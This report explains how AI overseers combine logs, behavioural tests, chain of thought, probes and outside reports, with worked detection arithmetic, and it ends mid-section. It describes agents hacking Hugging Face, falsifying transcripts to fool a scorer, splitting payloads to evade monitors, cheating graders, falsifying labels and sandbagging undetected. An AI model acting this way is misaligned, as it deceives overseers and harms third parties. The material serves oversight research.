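# Combining independent sources of evidence in AI oversight and evaluation

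## Channels of evidence and what makes them independent

AI oversight means finding out what an AI system does and whether its developers or users would forbid any of it. It includes the audits a developer runs before releasing a model, the monitoring of the model in use, and the investigation of incidents afterwards. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text. Many now work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps by running commands, opening files and calling other software. An agent can run for hours without a person watching, so its overseers rely on traces of the run, and every kind of trace leaves something out.

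An overseer who has only the record of an agent's actions can see that it deleted a file. The record may not show whether the deletion was an error or an attempt at concealment, and it will omit any action that bypassed the recording software. An overseer who has only test results knows only how the model behaved in the tests. Neither overseer can tell a system that did nothing wrong from one whose misconduct (any forbidden conduct, intended or not) leaves no trace in the evidence they have.

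*Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode. In a summary of the report, Taylor describes monitoring actions alone as a floor, because it works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating but is not sufficient. A second kind of evidence can help only to the extent that it fails on different cases from action monitoring.

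### Five channels

A channel is a route by which evidence about a system reaches an overseer. Each channel records evidence and fails in its own way. Five channels matter most for AI.

Logs are records that software makes of events as they happen. The most useful log of an agent's run is the transcript, which stores its messages, tool calls and results. In a behavioural test, an evaluator designs a situation, puts the model in it and watches what the model does. The characteristic weakness of these tests is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and so may behave differently than it would outside the test.

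A model's own words include its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, and its self-reports, which are its answers to questions about its conduct, aims or reasons. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch more misbehavior than one that sees only actions, because models that misbehave often write down that they are about to. They also warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety if the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

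Activations are the numbers a network produces internally as it computes. One tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise a property such as deception from those numbers. The last channel is outside reports from users, victims, security researchers or other companies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know they were doing it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

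The exact number of channels, five here, is not important. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four "oversight surfaces", including communication between agents, while the abstract of the full report lists five sources of signal, including memory architectures and honesty training. How the evidence is divided matters because developers increasingly rest their safety arguments on it, and counting one source as three overstates the support for those arguments. The formal version of such an argument is a safety case, which uses structured reasoning and evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

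### What a finding is worth

Medical testing has a clear vocabulary for the strength of a finding. Suppose 1,000 people take a home test for an infection and 20 of them have it (the numbers are invented). The base rate, which is how common the infection is before anyone looks at evidence, is 2%. The test comes up positive for 16 of the 20 infected people, so its hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is 80%. It also comes up positive for 49 of the 980 uninfected people, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

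Of the 65 people who test positive, 16 are infected, about one in four. The infection is rare, so this share is much lower than people expect when they read "80%" on the box. The likelihood ratio separates the test's contribution from that of the base rate. It is the probability of a finding if the condition is present divided by its probability if the condition is absent, here 80% divided by 5%, or 16. Multiplying the odds before the test (20 to 980, or 1 to 49) by 16 gives 16 to 49, which is again 16 people in 65. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 20% divided by 95%, or roughly 0.21, and 4 of the 935 people who test negative are infected.

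The same arithmetic applies to AI systems, with misconduct in place of infection and an agent's runs in place of people, but the inputs are much harder to get. Nobody has a list of the misconduct that every channel missed, so evaluators have to estimate hit rates in artificial settings where they know which runs contain misconduct. A hit rate from ordinary cases also may not hold against an agent that tries to evade the monitor, and Korbak and colleagues think most of the risk might lie in such cases.

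### Conditional independence

Suppose everyone takes a second, different test. Two good tests will agree with each other a great deal simply because both respond to the infection, and there is nothing wrong with that sort of agreement. The trouble starts with any agreement that is left over once the infection is accounted for. Two channels are conditionally independent if, given whether there is misconduct, one channel's finding tells nothing more about the other's. With M for misconduct and A and B for the two findings, this means:

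P(B | M, A) = P(B | M)

P(B | not M, A) = P(B | not M)

An overseer may multiply the two likelihood ratios only under these conditions. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a paper on how much agreement between sources should raise confidence in what they report, models independent sources in the same way. In its model, each source may be inaccurate, but its report responds to the fact it is about and is not affected by what the other sources report.

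If two tests each detect 80 of 100 infected people and are conditionally independent, the second will detect 16 of the 20 that the first missed. But if those 20 people all tested the day after exposure, too early for any swab to pick up the virus, the second test will miss them too, and the pair's hit rate will still be 80%. Early testing is then a shared cause, meaning one fact, fault or adversary that makes several channels err together. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, which takes COVID-19 as its application, describes the general pattern. Under positive dependence, the second test's hit rate rises among infected people the first test flagged and falls among those it missed, where a second test is most needed.

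Tests from different manufacturers can still be dependent. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* notes that tests based on the same biological phenomenon may well be dependent, so that a false negative on one makes a false negative on the other more probable. Dependence can also be helpful. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* describes a PCR test for the coronavirus and a test for antibodies. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then the infection may have cleared and the PCR test is likely to come back negative, so each test tends to work at the stage where the other fails. According to the same paper, medical researchers often assume independence anyway because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another.

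A pair of channels can satisfy one of the two equations above without satisfying the other. For example, two monitors might miss the same misconduct but raise false alarms on different harmless runs. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls conditional independence a strong assumption and uses separate correlations for people with the disease and people without it.

### Organisation, instrument and record

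People may call a second finding independent because it comes from a different organisation, uses a different instrument, or rests on a different record. Each kind of independence protects against a different failure. An outside organisation has less reason to keep quiet about bad news. A new instrument, such as another model or piece of software, may lack the blind spots of the old one. Only a separate record helps when the original data are incomplete or false.

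*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a similar division for audits of AI agents. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria, which are who controls the auditor, how far the auditor and the audited system share models, tools and hosting, and who could have altered the evidence without detection. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by a regulator's own auditor therefore gets a 0 if the auditor uses the audited company's model to review the agent's own account of itself. In the paper's numerical study, an outside firm using the audited system's model family finds 8.9% of the missed faults in the worst case, compared with 51.6% for an in-house team with a different model and better-protected records. The study uses assumed inputs rather than measured ones, so these percentages are not evidence about real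 audits. The ordering still seems plausible, because hiring outsiders does not remove a blind spot that their tools share with the audited system.

Their evidence grade measures whether someone could have tampered with a record, not whether a second record exists. Two people who read the same tamper-proof log still have only one source of evidence, and that log may be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander relay a case from a provider of verification software, which had to exclude 82 web addresses from its results because it might have read only part of each page. For 74 of them, the reading had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its instrument could take in. Anyone can verify that the checksum of such a reading is correct, but the checksum covers only the first part of the page.

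Suppose a company's agent is tidying a customer database and writes a script that deletes a table of complaints an hour after the session ends. The log covers only what happens during the session and doesn't store the contents of scripts. The company's safety team reads the log and finds no deletion. An outside firm hired by the company reads the same log with its own software and finds no deletion either. The board now has clean reports from two organisations that both did their work properly, but both missed the deletion because they relied on the same log. The hosting provider's record of the database's size would have shown the loss, and neither reviewer asked for it.

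Suppose the log lacks the decisive step in 30 of 100 such cases, and a careful reader spots it in nine out of ten of the rest. One reader finds 63 cases. A second reader whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's raises the total to about 69, but adding more readers can't raise it above 70. The second reader helps guard against inattention, but the two readers count as only one source of evidence about what the agent did outside the log.

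The problem gets worse when others repeat the reports. A journalist quotes the firm, an analyst quotes the journalist, and a regulator ends up with four documents that all rest on one log. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, where one original source reaches the analyst by several routes and looks like several sources. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), which reviews methods for deciding between conflicting sources, describes independent sources as ones that make their own observations instead of copying. It links this to the tendency of true reports to match and false ones to differ. An unusual mistake shared by several sources therefore suggests copying. A yes-or-no answer can be wrong in only one way, so any hint of copying has to come from the details reported with it.

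Real investigations tend to be independent in some respects and less so in others. After the Hugging Face attack, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they took no payment, that OpenAI set the scope, and that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a dump of the messages the agents had exchanged. Having two kinds of record strengthened the evidence, but both came from OpenAI, and agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. There was also so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A commenter on the report's LessWrong posting objected that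 the model they mostly used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the incident. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the findings with the same title, estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity, but its involvement still made the investigators' main tool less independent than their organisations were.

Activations raise the same problem less obviously, because a probe reads the model's internal states while a text monitor reads text. *Rogue AI agents*, a forum post on internal monitoring, asks whether such probes partly recover evidence already in the text the model is processing. If they do, the probe and the text monitor rely on some of the same evidence.

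### Catching and checking

An overseer can use a second channel to catch what the first one missed, by running it on the cases the first one passed and acting if either channel raises a flag. This finds more misconduct but also produces more false alarms. An overseer can also use the second channel to check what the first one reported, by running it on the flagged cases and acting only if both channels agree. This removes false alarms but also loses the real cases that the second channel wrongly clears. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the first approach the OR rule and the second the AND rule.

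When the base rate is low, checking positives costs much less than catching missed cases. With the home test above, checking positives requires a second test for 65 people, while catching missed infections requires one for 935, of whom 4 are infected. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes how HIV programmes use this difference. They give everyone a highly sensitive test, then give a highly specific one only to those who tested positive, so the second test can be slower and more expensive. Similarly, paying an expert to read every flagged transcript costs an AI developer far less than paying one to read them all.

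Catching misconduct and checking alarms also require different kinds of independence. To catch misconduct, the channels must not miss the same cases, and it matters little whether their false alarms coincide. When one channel checks another's alarms, shared false alarms matter and shared misses matter little, because a false alarm passes the check only if both channels make the same mistake about a harmless run.

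Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect second channel is useful for catching hazards the first one misses. If a person spots 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, together they would miss only 6%, so the assistant shouldn't be dismissed because 70% looks low in isolation. The 6% figure assumes that the two miss hazards independently, which Radpour does not measure for the laboratory. Radpour does note that this assumption fails when people defer uncritically to a wrong answer from the AI.

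One channel can serve for both checking and catching. METR tested GPT-5's abilities before OpenAI released the model. A low score on such a test may mean that the model lacks an ability or that it is holding back. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped check for this, by establishing that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The same review caught many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions from METR also raised METR's confidence that the results were not misleading, though this part of the check depended on OpenAI's word.

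Having several channels of evidence does not ensure that assessors catch problems or check one channel against another. *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (2026) examines university engineering projects in which students may use AI. The assessors had journals, oral questioning, repository histories, written reflections and the finished products, but found it difficult to relate them systematically across a whole cohort. A student could also have used AI for the code, journal, reflections and prepared explanations, so all of these would partly come from a single process. The paper recommends that a suspicious pattern across channels prompt an assessor to look more closely, but not directly determine the mark.

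## Logs and transcripts of what a system did

Software records an agent's action, storage preserves the record, a person or a program selects it for review, a reader interprets it, and the overseer reaches a verdict. Evidence of misconduct can be lost at any of these steps, and the share that survives them all is the product of the shares that survive each one. For illustration, suppose software records 90 of 100 forbidden acts, storage preserves 95% of those records, half of the preserved records are selected for review, and readers recognise 80% of the forbidden acts in them. The overseer then learns of about 34 of the 100 acts. This calculation holds even if the steps are not independent, as long as each rate refers only to the acts that survived the previous step.

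Overseers seldom know any of these rates, but the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack estimated some of them. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The investigators had a copy of that board as well as about 1,300 transcripts, so they could compare two records of the same events.

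### What gets recorded

A log can only help with the runs it covers. In a separate exercise at OpenAI, METR looked at the agents that the company runs internally on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. It estimated that about 75% to 94% of their traffic was eligible for monitoring, the news outlet CNA reported on 22 October 2026. The monitoring system therefore could not catch anything in the other 6% to 25%. The estimate covers all the traffic the system could have reviewed, so the share actually reviewed may be lower.

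OpenAI had earlier reported a much smaller gap, with less than 0.1% of traffic falling outside its monitoring, mainly in bespoke or local setups, according to the technology news site IT Brief UK. The two figures could both be right, because OpenAI's covered its internal coding agents and METR's covered internal agent traffic more broadly. But a reader who had seen only OpenAI's figure could easily have thought it covered everything the company's agents did internally.

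Outsiders cannot easily check METR's range. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, while OpenAI received the full 61 pages. METR and Redwood assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so coverage may since have improved. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, whose access can include its monitoring systems. That access may lead to better figures.

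If misconduct were spread evenly over the traffic, a monitor that catches 80% of the misconduct it sees would catch 60% to 75% of the total. But an even spread seems unlikely, because unusual work tends to happen in unusual setups, and an agent trying to escape monitoring would be most likely to succeed where the monitor doesn't reach.

Even a run that the log covers may lack details that an investigator later needs. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* points out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but that an organisation with plenty of documentation may still be unable to explain a single decision. It proposes a "proof drill", in which a team picks one recent case and tries to rebuild it from records within a set time, perhaps 72 hours. The file should contain:

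- the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times;
- the model, instructions and settings in force at the time;
- the information that shaped the outcome, and where it came from;
- who was responsible for review, what they checked, and what changed afterwards.

This seems a good test of whether records are usable, but it can't test coverage because the team starts from a case it already knows about.

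OpenAI's transcripts fell short of that list because they gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Those times help an investigator work out who followed whom when hundreds of agents are acting at once. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches with few of them. The investigators also couldn't question the unreleased model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

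### Gaps and falsified records

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. The agents worked in containers (sealed-off software environments) that sometimes reset, which erased recent events from the record, and some transcripts ended before the run did. By one estimate, resets removed 3% to 4% of what these agents did after finding the board.

Agents also falsified records deliberately. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set, in which some recorded tool calls did not match what the agent had run. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise. They think large-scale falsification probably did not happen, because they would then expect to see cases of intermediate severity as well. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the intermediate cases being visible, and more skilful falsification is harder to detect.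 The count is a minimum because the search missed several cases that the investigators already knew of. An earlier search for deception had found none of the falsified entries.

The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the permitted way. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool that scorer, never people, but the investigators still ended up with the falsified records. Grading agents on their transcripts gives them a reason to tamper with evidence that overseers will need later.

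The damage from tampering depends on where the record is kept. Agents commonly edited the log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a different mechanism. The board was more exposed, because by 19 July agents had administrator rights over a system that ran its host software, and OpenAI didn't make its copy until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. They consider it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, but can't rule it out because they had no transcripts from those last days.

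### Choosing what to read

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in this evaluation, so someone had to select the relevant transcripts. Wijk and colleagues at first worked with about 285 that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack on Hugging Face, such as mentions of its web domain. These transcripts turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack.

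The investigators discovered the shortfall by checking the message board against the transcripts. A complete set of transcripts would contain the action that created each message. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could find who wrote only three of them. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found who wrote six of the 15. It then searched for the source of around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them, though the true share is probably a little higher.

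The rise from three to six shows a weakness of the method. When a searcher can't find the action behind a message, the transcript may be missing or the searcher may have overlooked the action, so careless searching makes the records look less complete than they are.

For the investigators' last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and selected every run in the relevant week that contained the board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set. The investigators drew another 100 messages, excluding shared files, and had an AI agent search all the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent but not the action, in some cases because the message came after the transcript ended or fell in a period that a reset had wiped. One agent with such a gap in its record wrote in its reasoning that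 it was seeing messages of its own that it did not remember sending. The search found no author for the remaining message.

From this the investigators conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity in that week, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. With a 95% confidence interval, 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%, and 99 out of 100 with a share as low as just under 95%, so "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. The separate estimate of losses from resets is consistent with the transcripts capturing a bit over 90%, which makes a large hidden gap less likely.

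This check samples messages from the copy of the board, so it can find gaps in the transcripts but not in the copy itself. To find messages missing from the copy, an investigator has to start from the transcripts and look for messages that should be on the board. Wijk and colleagues did some of this by searching the transcripts for deleted messages and for communication elsewhere. They found that agents had also exchanged information in other places, including outside services, though these exchanges were probably only a small part of the total. Both searches would miss an exchange that took place elsewhere and is also missing from the transcripts.

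The 90% figure also applies only to activity on the board. OpenAI's rule selected transcripts that contained the board's address, and the check covered only messages on the board, so an agent that misbehaved without using the board would be absent from the set but not counted as missing. Because the check sampled messages, agents that posted more were more likely to appear in the sample, and an agent that only read the board could not appear at all.

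Matching a message on the board to an action in an agent's transcript establishes who wrote the message, but not whether it is true, because an agent that posts a false claim still leaves a matching message and action. The match also would not reveal a falsified entry elsewhere in the transcript that is unrelated to the board.

### The reader and the verdict

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly to have AI agents read them. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators ran twelve searches for particular behaviours over the full set of transcripts. For several of these searches, including one for agents evading security checks, they did not have time to read and use much of the resulting analysis.

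The readers made plain mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. People can catch such errors when they have time to check the work.

Bias in the reader's judgement is harder to catch. Wijk and colleagues found that the AI readers often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look routine. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to review the case, it replied that the first may have *overstated* the concern, because the agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the board. The second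 reader did not correct the bias because it had the same one. The investigators noticed no lies from the AI readers, but they were not confident that they would have, so they could not rule out that the readers had misled them on purpose.

They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But people could not have read the material in the time available, so the realistic alternative to an unreliable reader was to leave most of it unread.

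OpenAI routinely monitors its coding agents in a similar way. According to IT Brief UK, an automated monitor reads the whole conversation and passes on to people only what looks problematic. These people can correct the monitor's false alarms but never see the problems it misses. Reading the whole conversation helps with some evasions. In one incident, an agent split the construction of a payload into small steps so that no single step looked obviously problematic, and a reader who judged each step separately could have passed every one.

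The verdict also depends on how strict the reader's criteria are. One search found that at least 20% of the agents in the set expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. A search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. People can check ten hits by hand, but the figure of roughly 700 agents that joined the attack also comes from an AI reader's classification, and nobody could check all of those transcripts in six days. A hypothetical false-alarm rate of 2% would add at most 26 agents to that count, which is a small change, but in a search with only five real hits, 26 false ones would far outnumber them.

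### What a complete log leaves out

Even a complete and unaltered log, read perfectly, would not settle why an agent did something. The actions of the agent that split up its payload could fit either an agent following badly worded instructions or one determined to evade the rules. The more useful evidence came from changing the instructions. OpenAI found that the wording of its own developer prompt had encouraged the agent, and when the company changed that wording, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

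The Hugging Face attack raises the same difficulty. An agent might break into the servers to steal the answers to its task or to learn how the scorer worked, and many of its commands would be the same either way. Wijk and colleagues had to use the agents' chains of thought to tell these motives apart. An AI reader judged the main motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. It chose learning about the scorer for around 60% of them and getting answers or other agents' transcripts for roughly 30%. The investigators consider the distinction between the two motives often ambiguous.

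A log also can't show what a system would have done in circumstances that never arose. The investigators found no agent that tried to warn a human about the attack. Few considered it, and some of those wrote that they saw no way to do so, though they did not look for one. The transcripts can't show whether these agents would have used a reporting button if they had had one. They also can't show whether the agents would have been willing to cause more severe harm in other circumstances, a question outside the investigation's agreed scope.

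The absence of misconduct from a log is similarly ambiguous. The model may be unwilling to misbehave, or it may have lacked the opportunity or the ability at the time. According to thezvi, Apollo Research, one of the assessors that signed with OpenAI in November, plans to examine the claim that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' safeguards during internal use. Logs are the natural evidence for that claim, but only for the activity they cover. They are much weaker evidence of whether a model would make the attempt if it had the chance. To find that out, an evaluator has to give the model the chance and watch what it does.

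## Tests of how a model behaves

A model's output varies from run to run, so an evaluator measures how often it misbehaves by running it many times through a scenario that gives it the chance. A grader, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides which runs count as failures. The result is a rate, such as 12 failures in 200 runs.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model OpenAI released in September, describes a test of this kind that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. The test uses ExploitGym, the set of hacking problems central to the attack, in which a model must break into a designated target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in a nearby system that the model was not supposed to attack. Evaluators call this kind of planted temptation a honeypot. At maximum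 reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

### What zero failures supports

A clean result is compatible with a range of true failure rates, and the number of runs determines how wide that range is. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

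(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero failures in 300 runs leaves an upper bound of about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but a million similar runs in deployment could still contain 10,000 failures without contradicting the test result. To lower the bound to one in a million, an evaluator needs three million runs without a failure.

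Apollo Research's tests of Astra show how easily a small test can miss a real problem. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would find no falsified labels about 60% of the time. In a second version, whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% for this version. The rate measured in the first version was more than ten times that bound, although the two versions differed only in what the prompts explained, so applying the bound to the first version would have been badly wrong.

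The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs are ten repeats of each of 30 scenarios. If the model does much the same thing in every repeat, the test contains little more information than 30 runs would, and the bound for new scenarios of the same kind is closer to 10%. Even that bound requires the 30 scenarios to be a random sample of the situations the model will meet, but evaluators usually write scenarios with a particular worry in mind.

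Finally, the bound covers only failures that the grader recognises. If the grader catches a fraction h of failures (its hit rate), the bound after n clean runs becomes 3/(n × h). A grader that catches half the failures therefore leaves a bound of 2% after 300 clean runs. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 internal coding tasks and got no flags at the highest severity, which it reserves for actions in a broader misaligned plan. That limits the rate of such flags to about one in 18,000. But the company says only false alarms and artificial cases made to check the monitor have ever triggered this level, so the monitor's hit rate on real cases is unknown.

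### Situations and effort

UK AISI tested Astra on nearly the same question as OpenAI's honeypot and got a very different result. It simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. Its actions included writing malicious code as a contribution to an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When UK AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, the count fell to 2 of 500 runs.

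OpenAI's zero and UK AISI's 12% can both be correct, because OpenAI's honeypot test had two planted services, while UK AISI's test had a whole simulated internet. However, other language models simulated all of UK AISI's environment, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. UK AISI does not yet know how much this affected what Astra did.

A test may contain the right situation and still not push the model hard enough. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can or would do. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack found that agents became more likely to join the unauthorised message board as they were given harder tasks and more room to reason. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. A cheaper evaluation, with short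 runs and only solvable tasks, would probably have shown very little of this behaviour.

A model can also hold back on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform in evaluations and found that it seemed able to do so without alerting monitors designed to detect sandbagging. Because OpenAI had asked for this behaviour, the result gives little evidence about whether Astra would sandbag unprompted. It still weakens any argument that a model is safe because it scored badly on a dangerous task, unless other evidence, such as the review of GPT-5's reasoning that METR used, suggests that the model was really trying.

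### Evaluation awareness

Testers usually measure evaluation awareness as the share of runs in which a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. In an experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, that share rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 14% of samples. By September 2026, Apollo Research was finding awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at a high reasoning setting, and in 50.6% of Astra's at its maximum setting. The rates depend on the scenarios and the version of the model. For example, the trade publication Forkast reports an Apollo figure of 43% for one GPT-5.5 checkpoint.

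*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the pattern is not specific to OpenAI. Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in a model's activations as well as its words, and counts the audit transcripts in which awareness appears to have shaped a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the share of such transcripts was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection seems right, since a reader who knows only that 43% of transcripts are affected cannot correct the results.

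Models may behave better when they know they are being tested, and some experiments support this concern. Ivanov quotes an Anthropic system card reporting that misaligned behaviour increased moderately when researchers suppressed one internal signal of evaluation awareness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, that added one line to a honeypot prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate at which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for Fable 5.1, released two months earlier, fell from 57% to 53%. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes a study of ten mostly older models that were told to follow a rule. Their compliance differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points between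 being told that someone might monitor their answers and being told that nobody would.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the reverse. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behavior in similar situations from real use. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of this gap. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, perhaps because they mistook the warning for such an instruction. The test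 cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the result is a good reason not to assume that awareness of being tested always makes a model look better.

Correlations between test awareness and behavior can also mislead. Across all of Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5 deceived less in samples where it showed awareness of being tested, but Apollo found no consistent link within individual environments. Some environments produced more awareness and less deception than others, so Apollo stopped treating the overall correlation as clear evidence that awareness made GPT-5 honest. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) cites another study in which researchers inserted or removed test-aware sentences in the reasoning of open-weight models, with limited effect on what the models did. The written sentence may result from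 the model's belief that it is being tested, in which case deleting the sentence would leave the belief in place.

One response is to build tests from real work. For its simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI took past requests from its own employees and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn. Astra still wrote about being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra had 53% fewer serious misconduct flags than Sol. This difference hardly changed (57% fewer) when OpenAI dropped every case in which either model wrote about being evaluated. The check is useful, but it can't remove evaluation awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

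### Grading

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the model's cheating complicated grading. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used for grading.

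METR normally counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but it also removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Estimates from the same runs therefore differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how the evaluator scores cheating.

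None of the three is clearly right. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits a skill the task was not meant to measure. The highest figure is also far longer than the test's longest tasks, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts at about a day of human work. METR considers none of the numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

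A grader is sometimes right when the person checking it disagrees. On a benchmark that peralice's team was developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the environments. Peralice skimmed the few runs that the grader had flagged and at first took them for false alarms, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its own code.

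### Test conditions and real use

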